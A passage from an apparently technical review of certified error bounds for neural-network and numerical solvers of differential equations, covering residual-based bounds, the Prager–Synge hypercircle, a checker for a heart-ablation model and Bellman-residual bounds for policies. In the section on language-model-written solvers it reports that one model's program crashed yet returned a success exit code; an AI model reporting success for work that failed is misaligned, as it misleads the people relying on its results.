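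Using squares of equal size wastes computation where the function barely changes. Gründler and colleagues' program, AdaQuad, uses interval arithmetic to bound the network and its derivatives over each box, which gives a lower and an upper limit for the integral. It then splits only the boxes that contribute most to the gap between the two limits. If the selected boxes account for at least a share θ of the gap, and splitting reduces their contribution to a fraction ρ of its previous value, each round multiplies the total gap by at most 1 − θ(1 − ρ). With θ = ρ = ½ this factor is 0.75, and ten rounds leave at most 6 per cent of the gap. However, the number of boxes grows with each round, and the published experiments have only one or two dimensions.

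### Errors that grow with time

For a system that changes over time according to x′ = f(t, x), Hillebrecht and Unger (2022), in *Certified machine learning*, prove that

error at time t ≤ e^(Lt) · (initial error) + ∫₀ᵗ e^(L(t−s)) δ(s) ds.

Here δ(s) is an upper limit on the residual at time s, and L is a *Lipschitz constant*, meaning that when x changes, f changes by at most L times as much as x does.

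The same exponential growth limited the reduced basis method for Burgers' equation, and it can make the bound far too large. In Hillebrecht and Unger's example x′ = −2x, the constant L is 2, even though neighbouring solutions move towards each other. For linear equations, they replace L with the actual growth rate, here −2. With an initial error of 0.001 and a constant residual of 0.001, the bound at t = 2 is 0.081 using L = 2 and 0.0005 using the rate −2.

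The theorem is sound, but its inputs may be wrong. For nonlinear problems, Hillebrecht and Unger estimate L from its largest value at the collocation points, and they warn that too few points can make the estimate too small and invalidate the bound. The integral also needs limits on the residual between sampled times, which Haugen and colleagues suggest their rigorous integration could provide. To save time, Hillebrecht and Unger train a second network to imitate the bound. They call its output an error indicator because it is not proven to lie above the error.

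### Choosing how to measure the residual

An error bound based on the residual's largest value can far exceed the actual error. If the rod's residual is 10 sin(100πx), the Poisson estimate gives a bound of 1.25, but the actual error is 0.0001 because the positive and negative parts almost cancel. The dual norm from the reduced basis method accounts for some of this cancellation because it measures the residual only against fields with a limited total gradient. Here it is 0.0225, which gives an error bound of 0.011.

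Ernst and colleagues give another reason for basing their certificates on the dual norm. Physics-informed training usually minimises the integrated square of the residual, but making this small does not in general make the error small in the norm natural to the equation, especially on complicated shapes. With the dual norm, proven constants give both upper and lower bounds on the error. A lower bound above the tolerance proves that the answer is not accurate enough, which a large upper bound cannot do.

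Computing the dual norm normally means solving another problem on the same region, and people often choose a network to avoid meshing that region. Ernst and colleagues use two simple shapes instead, one inside the region, such as a disc, and one around it, such as a square. The dual norm is a maximum over test fields. Any test field on the disc becomes a test field on the region when extended by zero, so the maximum over the disc is a lower bound. For the upper bound, they extend the residual to the square, which admits more test fields. Fast solvers exist for both shapes, and the method requires the network's values at points but not its weights.

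One source of error remains because the solver searches only a finite-dimensional space of test fields, which can only lower the maximum it finds. *A posteriori analysis of neural network approximations of partial differential equations* (Führer and Rojas, 2025) proves that, for well-posed problems, the error is equivalent to the sum of the residual's projection onto a finite-dimensional space and a remainder. A program can compute the projection and can often compute an upper bound for the remainder. The paper proposes including both parts in the training objective, or training on the projection while monitoring both.

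Stability is weaker when the goal is to infer a cause from measurements, such as a hidden heat source from a few temperatures. Katende (2026), in *No-Harm Physics-Informed Inverse Learning with Residual-Calibrated Uncertainty*, assumes an estimate of the form

error ≤ C · (residuals + measurement noise)^p,

with p between 0 and 1, valid only for causes within a restricted class. With C = 1 and p = ½, noise of 0.01 alone allows an error of 0.1, however well the network is trained. Katende's program computes such a radius for the network's answer and for a conventional one, and falls back on the conventional answer if the network's radius is larger by more than a set tolerance. The radius in the numerical tests also contains adjustable weights and a measure of unfinished training, so the theorem does not directly cover it.

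### Neural operators between the grid points

With a neural operator the sampling problem occurs twice, because the input is also a function. Hsiang and colleagues give a counterexample. Their operator keeps the average of its input, halves the lowest-frequency wave and removes everything else. The input is sin(2πx), and the perturbation is 0.1 · (1 − cos(16πx)), which is zero at the eight grid points 0, 1/8, …, 7/8. A verifier that works with grid values therefore receives the same values with and without the perturbation, and finds no change. But the perturbation has an average of 0.1, so the operator's output rises by 0.1 everywhere.

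Their remedy, *function-space certification*, carries upper and lower bound functions through the layers instead of bounds on grid values. Each Fourier layer computes an integral, which they enclose using a proven limit on the integration error. Doing the same for derivatives gives a residual bound at every point. They certify the ideal operator on functions, but users run a version of it on a grid, so the difference between the two needs a separate bound. The method does not cover rounding error either.

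The table compares their certified error bounds with those of Mukherjee and colleagues, who certify residuals with existing tools. Most of these tools use bound propagation, which computes output ranges layer by layer. The reference errors come from exact or conventional numerical solutions. The figures for the Poisson and Helmholtz equations are maximum errors, and the others are integrated errors.

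| Equation | Source | Certified bound | Reference error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave, 1D | Mukherjee and colleagues | 0.00047 | 0.00025 | 1.9 |
| Poisson, 2D | Mukherjee and colleagues | 0.0040 | 0.0018 | 2.2 |
| Burgers | Mukherjee and colleagues | 0.19 | 0.064 | 2.9 |
| Poisson, 1D | Hsiang and colleagues | 0.016 | 0.0031 | 5.2 |
| Poisson, 2D | Hsiang and colleagues | 0.37 | 0.0049 | 76 |
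| Burgers | Hsiang and colleagues | 1.0 | 0.0024 | 430 |
| Helmholtz, 1D | Hsiang and colleagues | 18 | 0.0007 | 26,000 |

The bounds for the neural operators are much looser, but the sampling gap does not explain this. For the one-dimensional Poisson equation, Hsiang and colleagues enclose the largest residual, 0.11, in an interval only 0.00001 wide. None of their residual calculations took more than ten minutes.

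How the networks were trained is probably part of the explanation. Mukherjee and colleagues fit each network to the equation of a single problem, which makes the residual itself small. The operators in the table learned mainly to match solutions, and a close match can still have a large residual. For example, an error of 0.001 · sin(20πx) is too small to see on a plot, but it produces a residual as large as 3.9 because taking two derivatives multiplies its amplitude by (20π)². For comparison, the largest residual of the two-dimensional Poisson operator is 2.9.

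The rest comes from the stability estimates. Hsiang and colleagues deliberately set the Helmholtz equation just below a resonance, where the error can be up to 50 times the residual in the integrated norm. A residual of 0.118 then gives a bound of 5.9, but the true error is 0.00028. The equation amplifies the part of the residual at the resonant frequency fifty times, so with an error this small, that part can be at most 0.0000055. The bound is much larger because it must hold even if the entire residual is at that frequency.

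For chaotic systems, a useful error bound may be out of reach, but the residual can still be informative. The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation is a standard model of chaos in space and time. Hsiang and colleagues apply an operator for it 25 times, using each output as the next input. The certified residual stays below 10 for eight steps and then jumps to about 100,000, which shows that the prediction no longer follows the equation. But bounding the error after those eight steps would require multiplying any initial error by at least e²⁰, or nearly 500 million.

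### A weather model

Certifying a residual requires a governing equation in closed form, which purely data-driven weather forecasting does not have. Hsiang and colleagues therefore certify a different property of a weather model. The model is a spherical Fourier neural operator with 572.5 million parameters that predicts 73 atmospheric variables six hours ahead. They prove that the temperature it predicts for the California region on the afternoon of 15 July 2023 is at most 47.240 °C, including between the grid points. The highest value they found by sampling the forecast is 47.194 °C. The calculation took 3.64 hours on one GPU.

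The certificate bounds the regional maximum of the prediction, not the forecast error, so it would still be correct if a thermometer in the region had shown 50 °C that afternoon. It also depends on how one interpolates the input between measurements, because the weather data come on a quarter-degree grid and the bound applies to the smooth function that Hsiang and colleagues fitted to them.

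## Checking an answer without trusting its solver

Hsiang and colleagues bound a network's residual by following the calculation through its layers, so they need the network's weights. Another approach is to have the solver supply evidence for its answer, which can be checked without knowing how the solver works. A *certifying algorithm* returns each answer with a *witness*, extra data that proves the answer correct. A small trusted program, the *checker*, tests the witness. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) counts more than 100 such algorithms.

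Their introductory example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with edges between some of them. The problem is to decide whether every point can be coloured red or green so that each edge joins a red point to a green one. A conventional program answers only yes or no, so the user has to trust it. If a certifying program answers yes, it also returns a colouring, which the checker tests edge by edge. If it answers no, it returns a closed path with an odd number of edges, such as a triangle. Colours would have to alternate along that path, so its starting point would need to be both red and green.

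The user has to understand why an odd closed path rules out a two-colouring. Only the programmer needs to know whether every graph without a two-colouring contains such a path, which is a harder question. If the checker rejects a witness, the answer may still be right, because the bug may have affected only the witness.

McConnell and colleagues also give a numerical example. If x₀ is a candidate for √a and a is at least 1, then

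|√a − x₀| = |a − x₀²| / (√a + x₀) ≤ |a − x₀²| / (1 + x₀).

For a = 2.5 and x₀ = 1.58, the bound is 0.0036 / 2.58, or about 0.0014. The bound is again a residual divided by a stability constant, and the checker needs only the candidate from the solver.

The checker could have bugs, but it is usually much simpler than the solver. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) calls formal proofs of complex graph programs intractable and develops a way to prove their checkers correct instead. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) explains that this takes two proofs, one that the checker accepts only valid witnesses and one that a valid witness implies a correct answer.

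### A potential and a current

A computed solution of a differential equation is usually only approximate, so its witness has to prove an error bound. William Prager and John Synge published a theorem in 1947 that provides such a bound. In electric conduction, the true solution obeys Ohm's law, which determines the current from the voltages, and conservation of charge, which requires as much current to leave each point as enters it. The method takes a *potential* (a voltage at every point) with the right values at the electrodes, and a separate current that conserves charge exactly. The difference between this current and the one Ohm's law gives for the potential bounds the error of both.

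In a small example circuit, a battery holds terminal A at 1 volt and terminal B at 0. Two 1-ohm resistors run in parallel from A to a junction M, and a third runs from M to B. The true voltage at M is 2/3 volt, and the true currents are 1/3 ampere through each of the parallel resistors and 2/3 ampere through the third.

Suppose a solver guesses 0.6 volts at M. Ohm's law then gives currents of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, which do not conserve charge, since 0.8 arrives at M and 0.6 leaves. Suppose the solver also guesses the currents 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, which do conserve charge. The squared gap between the two sets of currents is

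0.1² + 0² + 0.1² = 0.02.

The squared error of the Ohm's law currents is 0.0133, and that of the conserved currents is 0.0067. They add up to exactly 0.02. According to the Prager–Synge theorem this always happens, provided that one weights each squared current by the resistance:

(error of the potential's current)² + (error of the conserved current)² = gap².

This is Pythagoras' theorem, and it holds because the two errors are at right angles. This means that if we multiply the error in each resistor's voltage drop by the error in its conserved current, the products add up to zero. Regrouping the sum by junction shows why. Each junction contributes its voltage error times the net error current leaving it. The voltage error is zero at A and B, and the net error current is zero at M because the true current and the guessed one both conserve charge. In a continuous material, integrals replace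 the sums and integration by parts does the regrouping.

Neither error can therefore exceed the gap, which here is √0.02, or about 0.14. The stability constant is one, so it doesn't have to be derived. The right angle also places the true current on a sphere whose diameter joins the two guesses, so their midpoint is within half the gap of the true current. This is the *hypercircle* method, whose geometry Bertrand and Boffi (2019) review in *The Prager-Synge theorem in reconstruction based a posteriori error estimation*.

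The bound on the circuit's total resistance is tighter still. At 1 volt, the conductance (one divided by the resistance) equals the power the circuit consumes. The true potential minimises this power, so the guess gives an upper bound of 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.68. The squared total of a conserved current divided by its power gives a lower bound of 0.49 / 0.74 = 0.662. The resistance is therefore between 1.471 and 1.510 ohms (the true value is 1.5). Some of the guessed currents are off by 20 per cent, but the interval is less than 3 per cent wide because the bounds depend on the squares of the errors.

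Chouly, Duprez and colleagues point out in *A posteriori error estimation for coarse or distorted meshes* (2026) that the derivation assumes nothing about the shape of the mesh cells, so a bad mesh makes the bound pessimistic but not false. Their bound held in all 49 of their computations, many of them on deliberately damaged meshes. A popular estimator that compares the computed gradient with a smoothed version of itself underestimated the true error in every run on a square.

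### A checker for a heart electrode

*Certificate-Based Verification of Pulsed Field Ablation Models* (Dovelos, 2026) applies the hypercircle to a medical treatment in which high-voltage pulses kill heart muscle wherever the electric field is strong enough. In the main example, a metal electrode 1.25 mm in radius and 3 mm long touches the muscle, with blood around it and a boundary 50 mm away held at 0 volts. The aim is to certify the impedance, which in this model is the resistance between the electrode and that boundary.

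A *specification* states precisely what an output must satisfy. This one lists the geometry, the conductivities and the boundary conditions in about 220 lines of Python. The solver supplies a potential and a *stream function*, whose contour lines the current follows. A current derived from a stream function conserves charge whatever numbers the solver stores, even if they are rounded.

The checker never runs the solver. It first compares the boundary values with the specification and rejects the answer if they differ by even 10⁻⁹. It then integrates the gap over every cell in 256-bit interval arithmetic, so the bounds account for rounding error. For Dovelos's own solver, the bounds on the impedance are 93.950274 and 93.950276 ohms. A faster version in ordinary precision takes 1.09 seconds to check a solution that took 9.5 seconds to compute.

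Exact conservation matters because the penalty for violating it can be far larger than the field. *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, Dovelos's companion paper, also tests a bound that allows a current to gain or lose charge and adds a penalty when it does. For a current obtained by simple averaging from an accurate solution, the gap is 0.0000145, but the penalty is about 3,100, compared with a field of size 0.10. Nearly all of the squared charge error comes from two cells one nanometre wide. A better current would reduce the penalty, but eliminating it requires exact conservation.

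### Wrong programs that converge

Engineers usually check a simulation with a *mesh study*, solving the problem on finer and finer grids to see whether the results settle. *Perspective* (Roache, 1994) proposed the *grid convergence index*, which estimates the error from how the results change. If each halving of the grid spacing multiplies the change in the result by R, and R is below 1, the remaining changes add up to R/(1 − R) times the last one. The index multiplies this sum by a safety factor, often 1.25.

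This is not a proven bound. Dovelos ran a mesh study with FEniCSx, a widely used finite element package, on meshes without extra refinement near the electrode's corners. The upper end of the resulting band was 93.9499 ohms, just below the true impedance. A more cautious safety factor of 3 would have widened the band enough to include the true value, and the certified intervals contained it on every mesh. When FEniCSx computed both fields on the checker's grid, the resulting bounds matched those from Dovelos's solver to every printed digit.

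A mesh study also compares a solver only with itself, so a program that solves the wrong equation can pass. To test this, Dovelos gave the specification to two language models. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a correct 88-line program, and the checker confirmed the impedance it computed to within 0.1 per cent. Dovelos then planted five one-line bugs in that program, one at a time. Qwen 3.8, a smaller open model, wrote two programs. One crashed without producing a usable number but returned an exit code for success. The other left the electrode voltage out of its equations, so the potential was zero everywhere except on the boundary.

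All six wrong programs that ran passed the mesh study, because they converged smoothly on grids with spacings of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 mm, but the certificate supported none of them.

| Error in the program | Reported impedance (ohms) | R | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top boundary insulating instead of at 0 volts | 94.16 | 0.40 | Rejected: wrong boundary values |
| Voltage on the electrode's bottom face only | 390.9 | 0.31 | Rejected: wrong boundary values |
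| Conductivities of muscle and blood swapped | 136.7 | 0.45 | Refuted: 88.62 to 93.98 |
| Weight for rotational symmetry missing | 0.393 | 0.29 | Refuted: 40.34 to 93.98 |
| Factor 2π missing in the current | 590.0 | 0.40 | Refuted: 93.90 to 93.98 |
| Electrode voltage missing from the equations (Qwen) | 0.000063 | 0.44 | Unsupported: 0.000063 to 93.98 |

"Refuted" means the reported impedance lies outside the certified interval. "Unsupported" means it lies inside, but the interval is too wide to confirm it. The error at the top boundary is the hardest to notice, because the impedance is only 0.2 per cent off. When the factor 2π is missing, the potential is right and its interval is narrow, but the program reports the wrong number.

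These programs return only a potential, so a separate untrusted program, the adapter, computes the conserved current, which takes about as long as the original solve. The adapter is so effective that the upper limit matches the true impedance to four decimals even when the potential is zero everywhere off the boundary. We therefore cannot judge the tested program's potential from the upper limit of 93.98 in the table, only from the lower limit and the gap.

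The result of the check also depends on who supplies the current. In Dovelos's earlier experiment, a solver with swapped conductivities supplied its own current, and the resulting interval ran from 88.6 to 220.9 ohms. This was too wide to support the solver's reported value of 136.8 ohms, but it did not rule that value out.

Three programs from language models are too few to estimate how often such models make mistakes. Other checks would also have caught some of these errors. An order-of-magnitude check would have shown that the Qwen program was wrong, but it would have missed four of the five planted bugs.

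Where the grid is good, a mesh study can give a much narrower error band for local quantities than the certificate does. For the field in a 0.25 mm tile of muscle at the edge of the predicted lesion, the mesh study gives a band of about ±0.00001 per cent, and the certificate ±7 per cent. The certificate's band is wider because it must cover the case where the whole gap lies in that one tile.

### Certificates for single predictions

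The same checker works for learned surrogates if they output both fields. Dovelos trained two small networks to predict coefficients for a reduced basis, with separate snapshots for the potential and the stream function. Boundary values are built in, so every prediction passes the specification check. One network takes the ratio of blood to muscle conductivity as its input and learned from 17 solutions. The other also takes the electrode's length and learned from 64 solutions.

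In 32 tests, every certified interval contained the true impedance. The theorem guarantees this, so the result mainly tests the implementation. The intervals were at most 0.0021 per cent wide in the 18 tests inside the training range, and from about 0.3 to 25 per cent wide in the 14 tests outside it. A user can therefore see from the width that a prediction has become unreliable, without knowing where the training range ends.

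The network with one input also predicts the impedance directly. This prediction was off by 0.02 to 0.9 per cent inside the range and by 19 to 140 per cent outside, and the certified intervals excluded it in all 12 tests. The impedance computed from the same network's fields was far more accurate.

Dovelos compared the certificates with *conformal prediction*, which sets the width of an interval from a model's errors on held-out cases. The calibration used 20 cases for one network and 24 for the other, with a nominal coverage of 90 per cent. Inside the training range, the conformal intervals contained the true value in 17 of 18 tests and were similar in width to the certified ones. Outside it, they contained the true value in none of 14. This does not contradict the conformal guarantee, which assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, because the tests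 outside the range break that assumption by design. The certificates do not rely on this assumption, but they require the governing equation.

A network is not essential here, because Galerkin projection could find the coefficients from the same snapshots.

### Small errors in very thin cells

A Fourier neural operator, which predicts the whole field without snapshots, did much worse at first. Its certified intervals were more than 1,000 times as wide as the impedance, although its median error in a typical test inside the training range was 0.36 millivolts for an electrode at 1 volt, and its largest was 9 millivolts.

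The cause was the checker's grid. The field changes so sharply at the electrode's corners that the grid lines there are one nanometre apart. The grid is rectangular, so these lines continue across the whole region and create thousands of long, extremely thin cells. If the voltage error differs by 0.1 millivolts between the two sides of such a cell, the prediction contains a false field of

0.0001 V / 0.000000001 m = 100,000 V/m.

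For comparison, a lethal threshold of 700 V/cm at 1,000 volts corresponds to a field of 70 V/m at 1 volt. A voltage error δ across a cell of thickness h produces a false energy per unit area proportional to δ²/h, which grows as the cell gets thinner. Snapshot combinations avoid this because every snapshot is already smooth across these cells.

Another operator predicted the potential on a coarser, uniform grid with 0.2 mm spacing, and its bounds were also useless. The accurate solution sampled on that grid gave no better bounds, because the grid cannot resolve the field at the electrode's edge.

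The successful approach mapped the operator's output onto a mesh of 12,911 triangles, which are tiny only near the corners. Dovelos then trained the operator to minimise the energy of its error instead of the squared error at the grid points. On this mesh, the energy of the error is almost exactly proportional to the squared gap that the checker measures. The table gives the certified widths for the 12 tests inside the training range.

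| Output and training | Certified width |
|---|---|
| Rectangular grid, trained on errors at grid points | 1,000 to 3,500 times the impedance |
| Triangle mesh, no retraining | 2.8–5.1% |
| Triangle mesh, trained on energy, 64 solutions | 0.89–1.37% |
| The same with 256 solutions | 0.93–1.30% |
| The same with twice as many Fourier modes in each direction | 0.57–0.84% |

More training data made little difference, but more Fourier modes brought the width of every interval below the 1 per cent target. Dovelos tried these last variants after seeing an earlier operator's results on the same tests, so the final widths may make the method look slightly better than it is. Outside the training range, the intervals still contained the true value, but their widths ranged from 0.09 to 42 times the impedance.

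The prediction saved little time. It takes 0.27 seconds, and FEniCSx solves the same problem in 0.7 seconds, but either answer then needs a check of about 1.1 seconds. The certified prediction therefore saves about 0.4 seconds out of 1.8, and its interval is 200,000 to 300,000 times wider than that of the FEniCSx solution. An iterative solver starting from zero needed three iterations to reach a width of 0.0014 per cent, and starting from the prediction saved only one of them, or 0.18 seconds.

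The surrogate might save time on larger problems, because solving time grows faster than checking time. With Dovelos's own solver, checking time falls from 15 to 4 per cent of solving time as the grid grows from 157,000 to 6.3 million values. Nobody has yet shown such a saving with this checker on a large three-dimensional problem.

### One problem and its physics

The experiment is a single-author case study of one linear, steady problem with rotational symmetry. The symmetry is only a convenience, and Dovelos expects the method to extend to three dimensions and to conductivities that increase with the field, where a related theorem applies. But the hypercircle in this form does not cover waves or flows that change over time. The checker, the adapter and Dovelos's solver also share the code that decides which grid points lie on a boundary, so a mistake there would affect all three.

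A certificate can cover some uncertainty about the physics. Charge conservation and the electrode voltages do not depend on the conductivities, so a blend of two certificates for different conductivity ratios is admissible for every ratio in between. With 17 certificates, Dovelos proves that at 1,000 volts and a threshold of 700 V/cm, the lesion is between 3.50 and 3.75 mm deep for all ratios from 1.7 to 3.75. This depth is based on the average field in each 0.25 mm tile, so a tile counted as spared may still contain points above the threshold.

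The threshold itself is much less certain, and no error certificate can show which value is right. Dovelos cites work by Petras and colleagues in which thresholds of 270 to 500 V/cm fit the measured depth of lesions, but 790 to 1,000 V/cm fit their width.

It can, however, narrow down the possible causes of a disagreement. For a catheter with two electrodes at 500 volts, an earlier model by Meckes and colleagues predicts a depth of 2.28 mm, while Dovelos certifies 2.75 to 3.00 mm over the same range of conductivity ratios. Numerical error in Dovelos's computation cannot explain the difference. The cause could still be the catheter's assumed shape or orientation, the way conductivity changes with field and temperature, or numerical error in the earlier model. Depths measured in living tissue average 2.25 mm with a standard deviation of 0.85 mm, a spread too wide to decide between the two models.

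## Policies that have an equation of their own

The certificates described so far depend on the known equations that heat and electric charge obey. A policy chooses actions, and no law of physics determines which action is right. But if someone specifies the cost of each action and supplies a *dynamics model*, which describes how each action changes the system's state, finding the best policy becomes a mathematical problem. The costs of the best policy satisfy an equation, and a program can insert any candidate into that equation and measure the residual.

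### The Bellman equation

A system in state s takes action a, pays the cost c(s, a) and moves to a new state s′, possibly at random. A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 makes later costs count for less: a cost k steps ahead has weight γᵏ. The *value function* V*(s) is the lowest expected total of discounted costs from s onwards. It satisfies the *Bellman equation*,

V*(s) = min over a of [c(s, a) + γ · E V*(s′)],

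where E is the average over the next states in the dynamics model. The equation holds because the cheapest total consists of a cost now plus the cheapest total from wherever the system goes next. Problems stated in rewards fit the same form, with rewards as negative costs.

A neural network can supply a candidate V̂. The *Bellman residual* of V̂ at s is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, computed with V̂, minus V̂(s). The network also defines a *greedy policy*, which takes whichever action minimizes the bracketed expression.

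### From the residual to the policy's loss

Let ε be the largest size of the residual over all states, and D the largest difference between V* and V̂. Replacing V* by V̂ on the right-hand side changes the result by at most γD, because neither averaging nor taking a minimum can enlarge a difference. So D ≤ γD + ε, which gives

value error ≤ ε / (1 − γ).

The bound on the value error is the Bellman residual divided by a stability constant, 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. If the policy is fixed, the problem has exactly the form Ax = b. The residual then equals (I − γP) times the value error, where P holds the transition probabilities (Maillard, Munos and colleagues, 2010, *Finite-Sample Analysis of Bellman Residual Minimization*). Unlike the constants of most physical problems, this one doesn't have to be worked out, because whoever states the problem chooses γ.

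The greedy policy's loss is its expected cost minus the optimal cost. To bound it, let U be the right-hand side of the Bellman equation computed with V̂. Since V* is the same right-hand side computed with V*, the two differ by at most γε/(1 − γ). The greedy policy's own cost also satisfies an equation with stability constant 1 − γ. Inserting V̂ into the right-hand side of that equation gives exactly U, and inserting U instead changes the result by at most γε. U is therefore within γε/(1 − γ) of the greedy policy's cost as well, and adding the two distances gives

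loss of the greedy policy ≤ 2γε / (1 − γ).

For a largest residual of 0.01, the bounds are:

| γ | 1/(1 − γ) | Value error at most | Loss at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 1.98 |

The bound on the loss is much larger in the second row, but so are the values. If the cost per step is between 0 and 1, the total cost can reach 10 in the first row and 100 in the second, so the loss is at most about 2 per cent of the possible range in both.

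The value bound cannot be improved in general. If V̂ is too high by 1 everywhere and γ is 0.99, the residual has size 0.01 and the bound is 1, which equals the true error. But adding the same number to every state's value does not change which action looks best, so the greedy policy is still optimal. The certificate is sound but not very informative in this case, because it allows a loss of 1.98.

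Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, prove a loss bound of the same form, 2γε/(1 − γ), but their ε is the value error, which nobody can compute without V*. They therefore substitute an older bound on the value error, a residual δ divided by 1 − γ, which gives 2γδ/(1 − γ)². For a residual of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 198 instead of 1.98. For tighter bounds they refer to a 1993 technical report by Ronald Williams and Leemon Baird. According to Maillard and colleagues, Williams and Baird (1994), in *Tight Performance Bounds on Greedy Policies Based on Imperfect Value Functions*, proved that the largest residual is related to the largest value error.

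Many learned policies are separate networks and are not greedy for any value function, but a similar argument covers them. Suppose that in every state, the bracket for the policy's own action exceeds V̂(s) by at most ε₁, and no action brings the bracket more than ε₂ below V̂(s). Then the policy's total cost is at most (ε₁ + ε₂)/(1 − γ) above the optimum. When ε₁ and ε₂ are both zero, these conditions are the optimality test that Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) use in *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* to build benchmark problems with known solutions. They point out that ordinary benchmarks only rank learning methods against each other, so the winner may still be far from the optimum.

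For a task with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the value error is at most the sum of the residuals at each step. *CC-AOS* (2026) proves this for problems in which the only decision is when to stop. Ten steps with residuals of 0.01 allow a value error of up to 0.1. Discounting at γ = 0.9 with the same residual gives the same bound, so 1/(1 − γ) can be thought of as a number of steps.

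The loss can also be much smaller than any of these bounds. *Taming "data-hungry" reinforcement learning?* (2024) proves that, near the optimum and under certain stability conditions, the loss is proportional to the square of the residual. This resembles the squared error of a single output in the reduced basis method. Turning this result into a certificate would require proving that the conditions hold and finding the constants.

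### Continuous time

For a machine that moves continuously, the counterpart of the Bellman equation is a differential equation. Let the state x change at the rate f(x) + g(x)u under the control u, and let the cost accrue at the rate Q(x) + uᵀRu, where Q penalises distance from a resting state and R penalises effort. The *Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation* is

0 = min over u of [Q(x) + uᵀRu + ∇V(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u)].

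Under the best control, V falls exactly as fast as the cost accumulates. The residual r(x) of a candidate V̂ is this minimum computed with V̂ in place of V, and the minimising u is the candidate's policy.

Liu (2026), in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions*, proves that if |r(x)| ≤ εQ(x) throughout a region, for some ε below 1, then

|V̂ − V*| ≤ εV* and excess cost of the policy ≤ 2ε/(1 − ε) · V*.

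For ε = 0.05, the policy costs at most 10.5 per cent more than the optimum.

The region must consist of all states where V̂ is below some level, and it must not touch the edge of the domain. V̂ must be continuously differentiable, bounded below, zero at the resting state and positive near it. The functions f, g and R must be continuous, and R must also be positive. Q must be positive away from the resting state and may approach zero only there.

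The proof tracks V̂ along the system's path. Under the candidate's policy, V̂ falls at least 1 − ε times as fast as the cost accrues. The path ends at rest, where V̂ is zero, so the policy's total cost is at most V̂/(1 − ε), with V̂ taken at the starting state. Under any other control that brings the system to rest, V̂ falls at most 1 + ε times as fast as the cost accrues, so no such control costs less than V̂/(1 + ε). Another control may leave the region on the way, so Liu counts only the cost after V̂ last exceeds its starting value. If V̂ is 100 at the starting state and ε is 0.05, the optimal cost is at least 95.2 and the policy's cost is at most 105.3.

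The upper limit r(x) ≤ εQ(x) alone already proves that the policy brings the system to rest. V̂ is then a *Lyapunov function*, meaning that it is zero at the resting state, positive elsewhere and falls along every path. Nothing follows about near-optimality, since V̂ could be far too high. (Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, describe the close parallel with barrier functions, which certify that a system stays within a safe set.)

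### A tiny residual with an unlimited error

Liu's condition compares the residual with the cost at the same state. A uniform limit would not do, as a counterexample without any control shows. The state follows dx/dt = −x from a start between −½ and ½, and the cost rate is x². The state decays as xe^(−t), so the total cost is x²/2. Now take the residual

r(x) = δ · ln 2 / |ln|x||,

which is never larger than δ. Along the path, |ln|x|| grows by 1 per unit of time, so the residual shrinks only about as fast as 1/t. The value error is the integral of the residual over the path, and this integral is infinite for every positive δ.

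A finite V̂ can have an error of any size, although none has exactly this residual. If the residual stays at δ until the state is within η of zero and then quickly drops to zero, the error is about δ · ln(|x|/η), which grows without limit as η shrinks. With δ = 0.001, x = 0.4 and η = 10⁻⁹, the error is about 0.02, a quarter of the true value of 0.08.

The system never quite reaches its target, so small errors can add up indefinitely. Discounting would prevent this by reducing the weight of late errors, but without it γ is 1 and the factor 1/(1 − γ) is infinite. Liu's condition instead requires the residual to shrink along with the cost, whose total is finite.

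### A certified pendulum

Liu tests the theorem on an inverted pendulum, whose state is an angle and an angular velocity, each between −1 and 1. A network with one hidden layer approximates V*. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which bounds a network's outputs over whole boxes of inputs, then searches for the smallest ε it can prove.

The residual and the cost both approach zero near the upright position, and the verifier reports spurious violations there. Within a distance of 0.1, Liu therefore bounds the second derivatives of the residual instead. A small correction to the network makes the residual and its slope exactly zero at the upright position, so a bound on the second derivatives also bounds the residual by a multiple of the squared distance.

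| Hidden units | Proven ε | Excess cost at most | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0013 | 0.26% | 27 s |
| 200 | 0.0022 | 0.44% | 28 s |
| 400 | 0.00022 | 0.044% | 132 s |
| 800 | 0.00014 | 0.028% | 654 s |

In a companion test with a fixed controller, where V̂ only has to predict the accumulated cost, the proven ε fell from 0.0016 with 100 hidden units to 0.000018 with 800.

These guarantees are very tight for a learned controller, but the pendulum has only two state variables, and Liu writes that verification remains challenging in higher dimensions. The theorem also covers only starting states in a level set of V̂ inside the square, which may leave out the corners.

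### Errors in the dynamics model

So far the dynamics have been known exactly. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Monotone Neural Policy Iteration for High-Dimensional First-Order Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equations*, allow for a model learned from data. They replace the derivatives in the equation with differences between points a distance h apart. For a given policy and a task of length T, they prove that the value error is at most

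mismatch with the final cost + T · (R + ηG) + boundary term.

R is the largest residual under the learned model, η is the largest error in the model's predicted velocity, and G is the largest slope of the network's value function. If the predicted velocity is off by η, the computed rate of change of the value is off by up to ηG at every moment. With T = 1, η = 0.01 and G = 2, the model error adds 0.02 to the bound even if the residual is zero. The boundary term covers influences from outside the region the program checks. Going from the difference equation to the original equation adds another error, which shrinks like √h under extra assumptions.

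They test this on a mass attached to a spring that stiffens as it stretches, with the force law fitted to noisy observations.

| Observations | Largest model error found | Value error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.099 | 0.034 |
| 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.014 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.013 |
| Exact model | 0 | 0.010 |

The model-error term exceeded the additional value error in all nine runs. This is encouraging but not a proof, because the model errors are maxima over a finite grid and the fitted formula already had the correct form. On a real machine, η would have to come from physical knowledge or measurements. It cannot be determined from the residual, because the program computes the residual with the same model.

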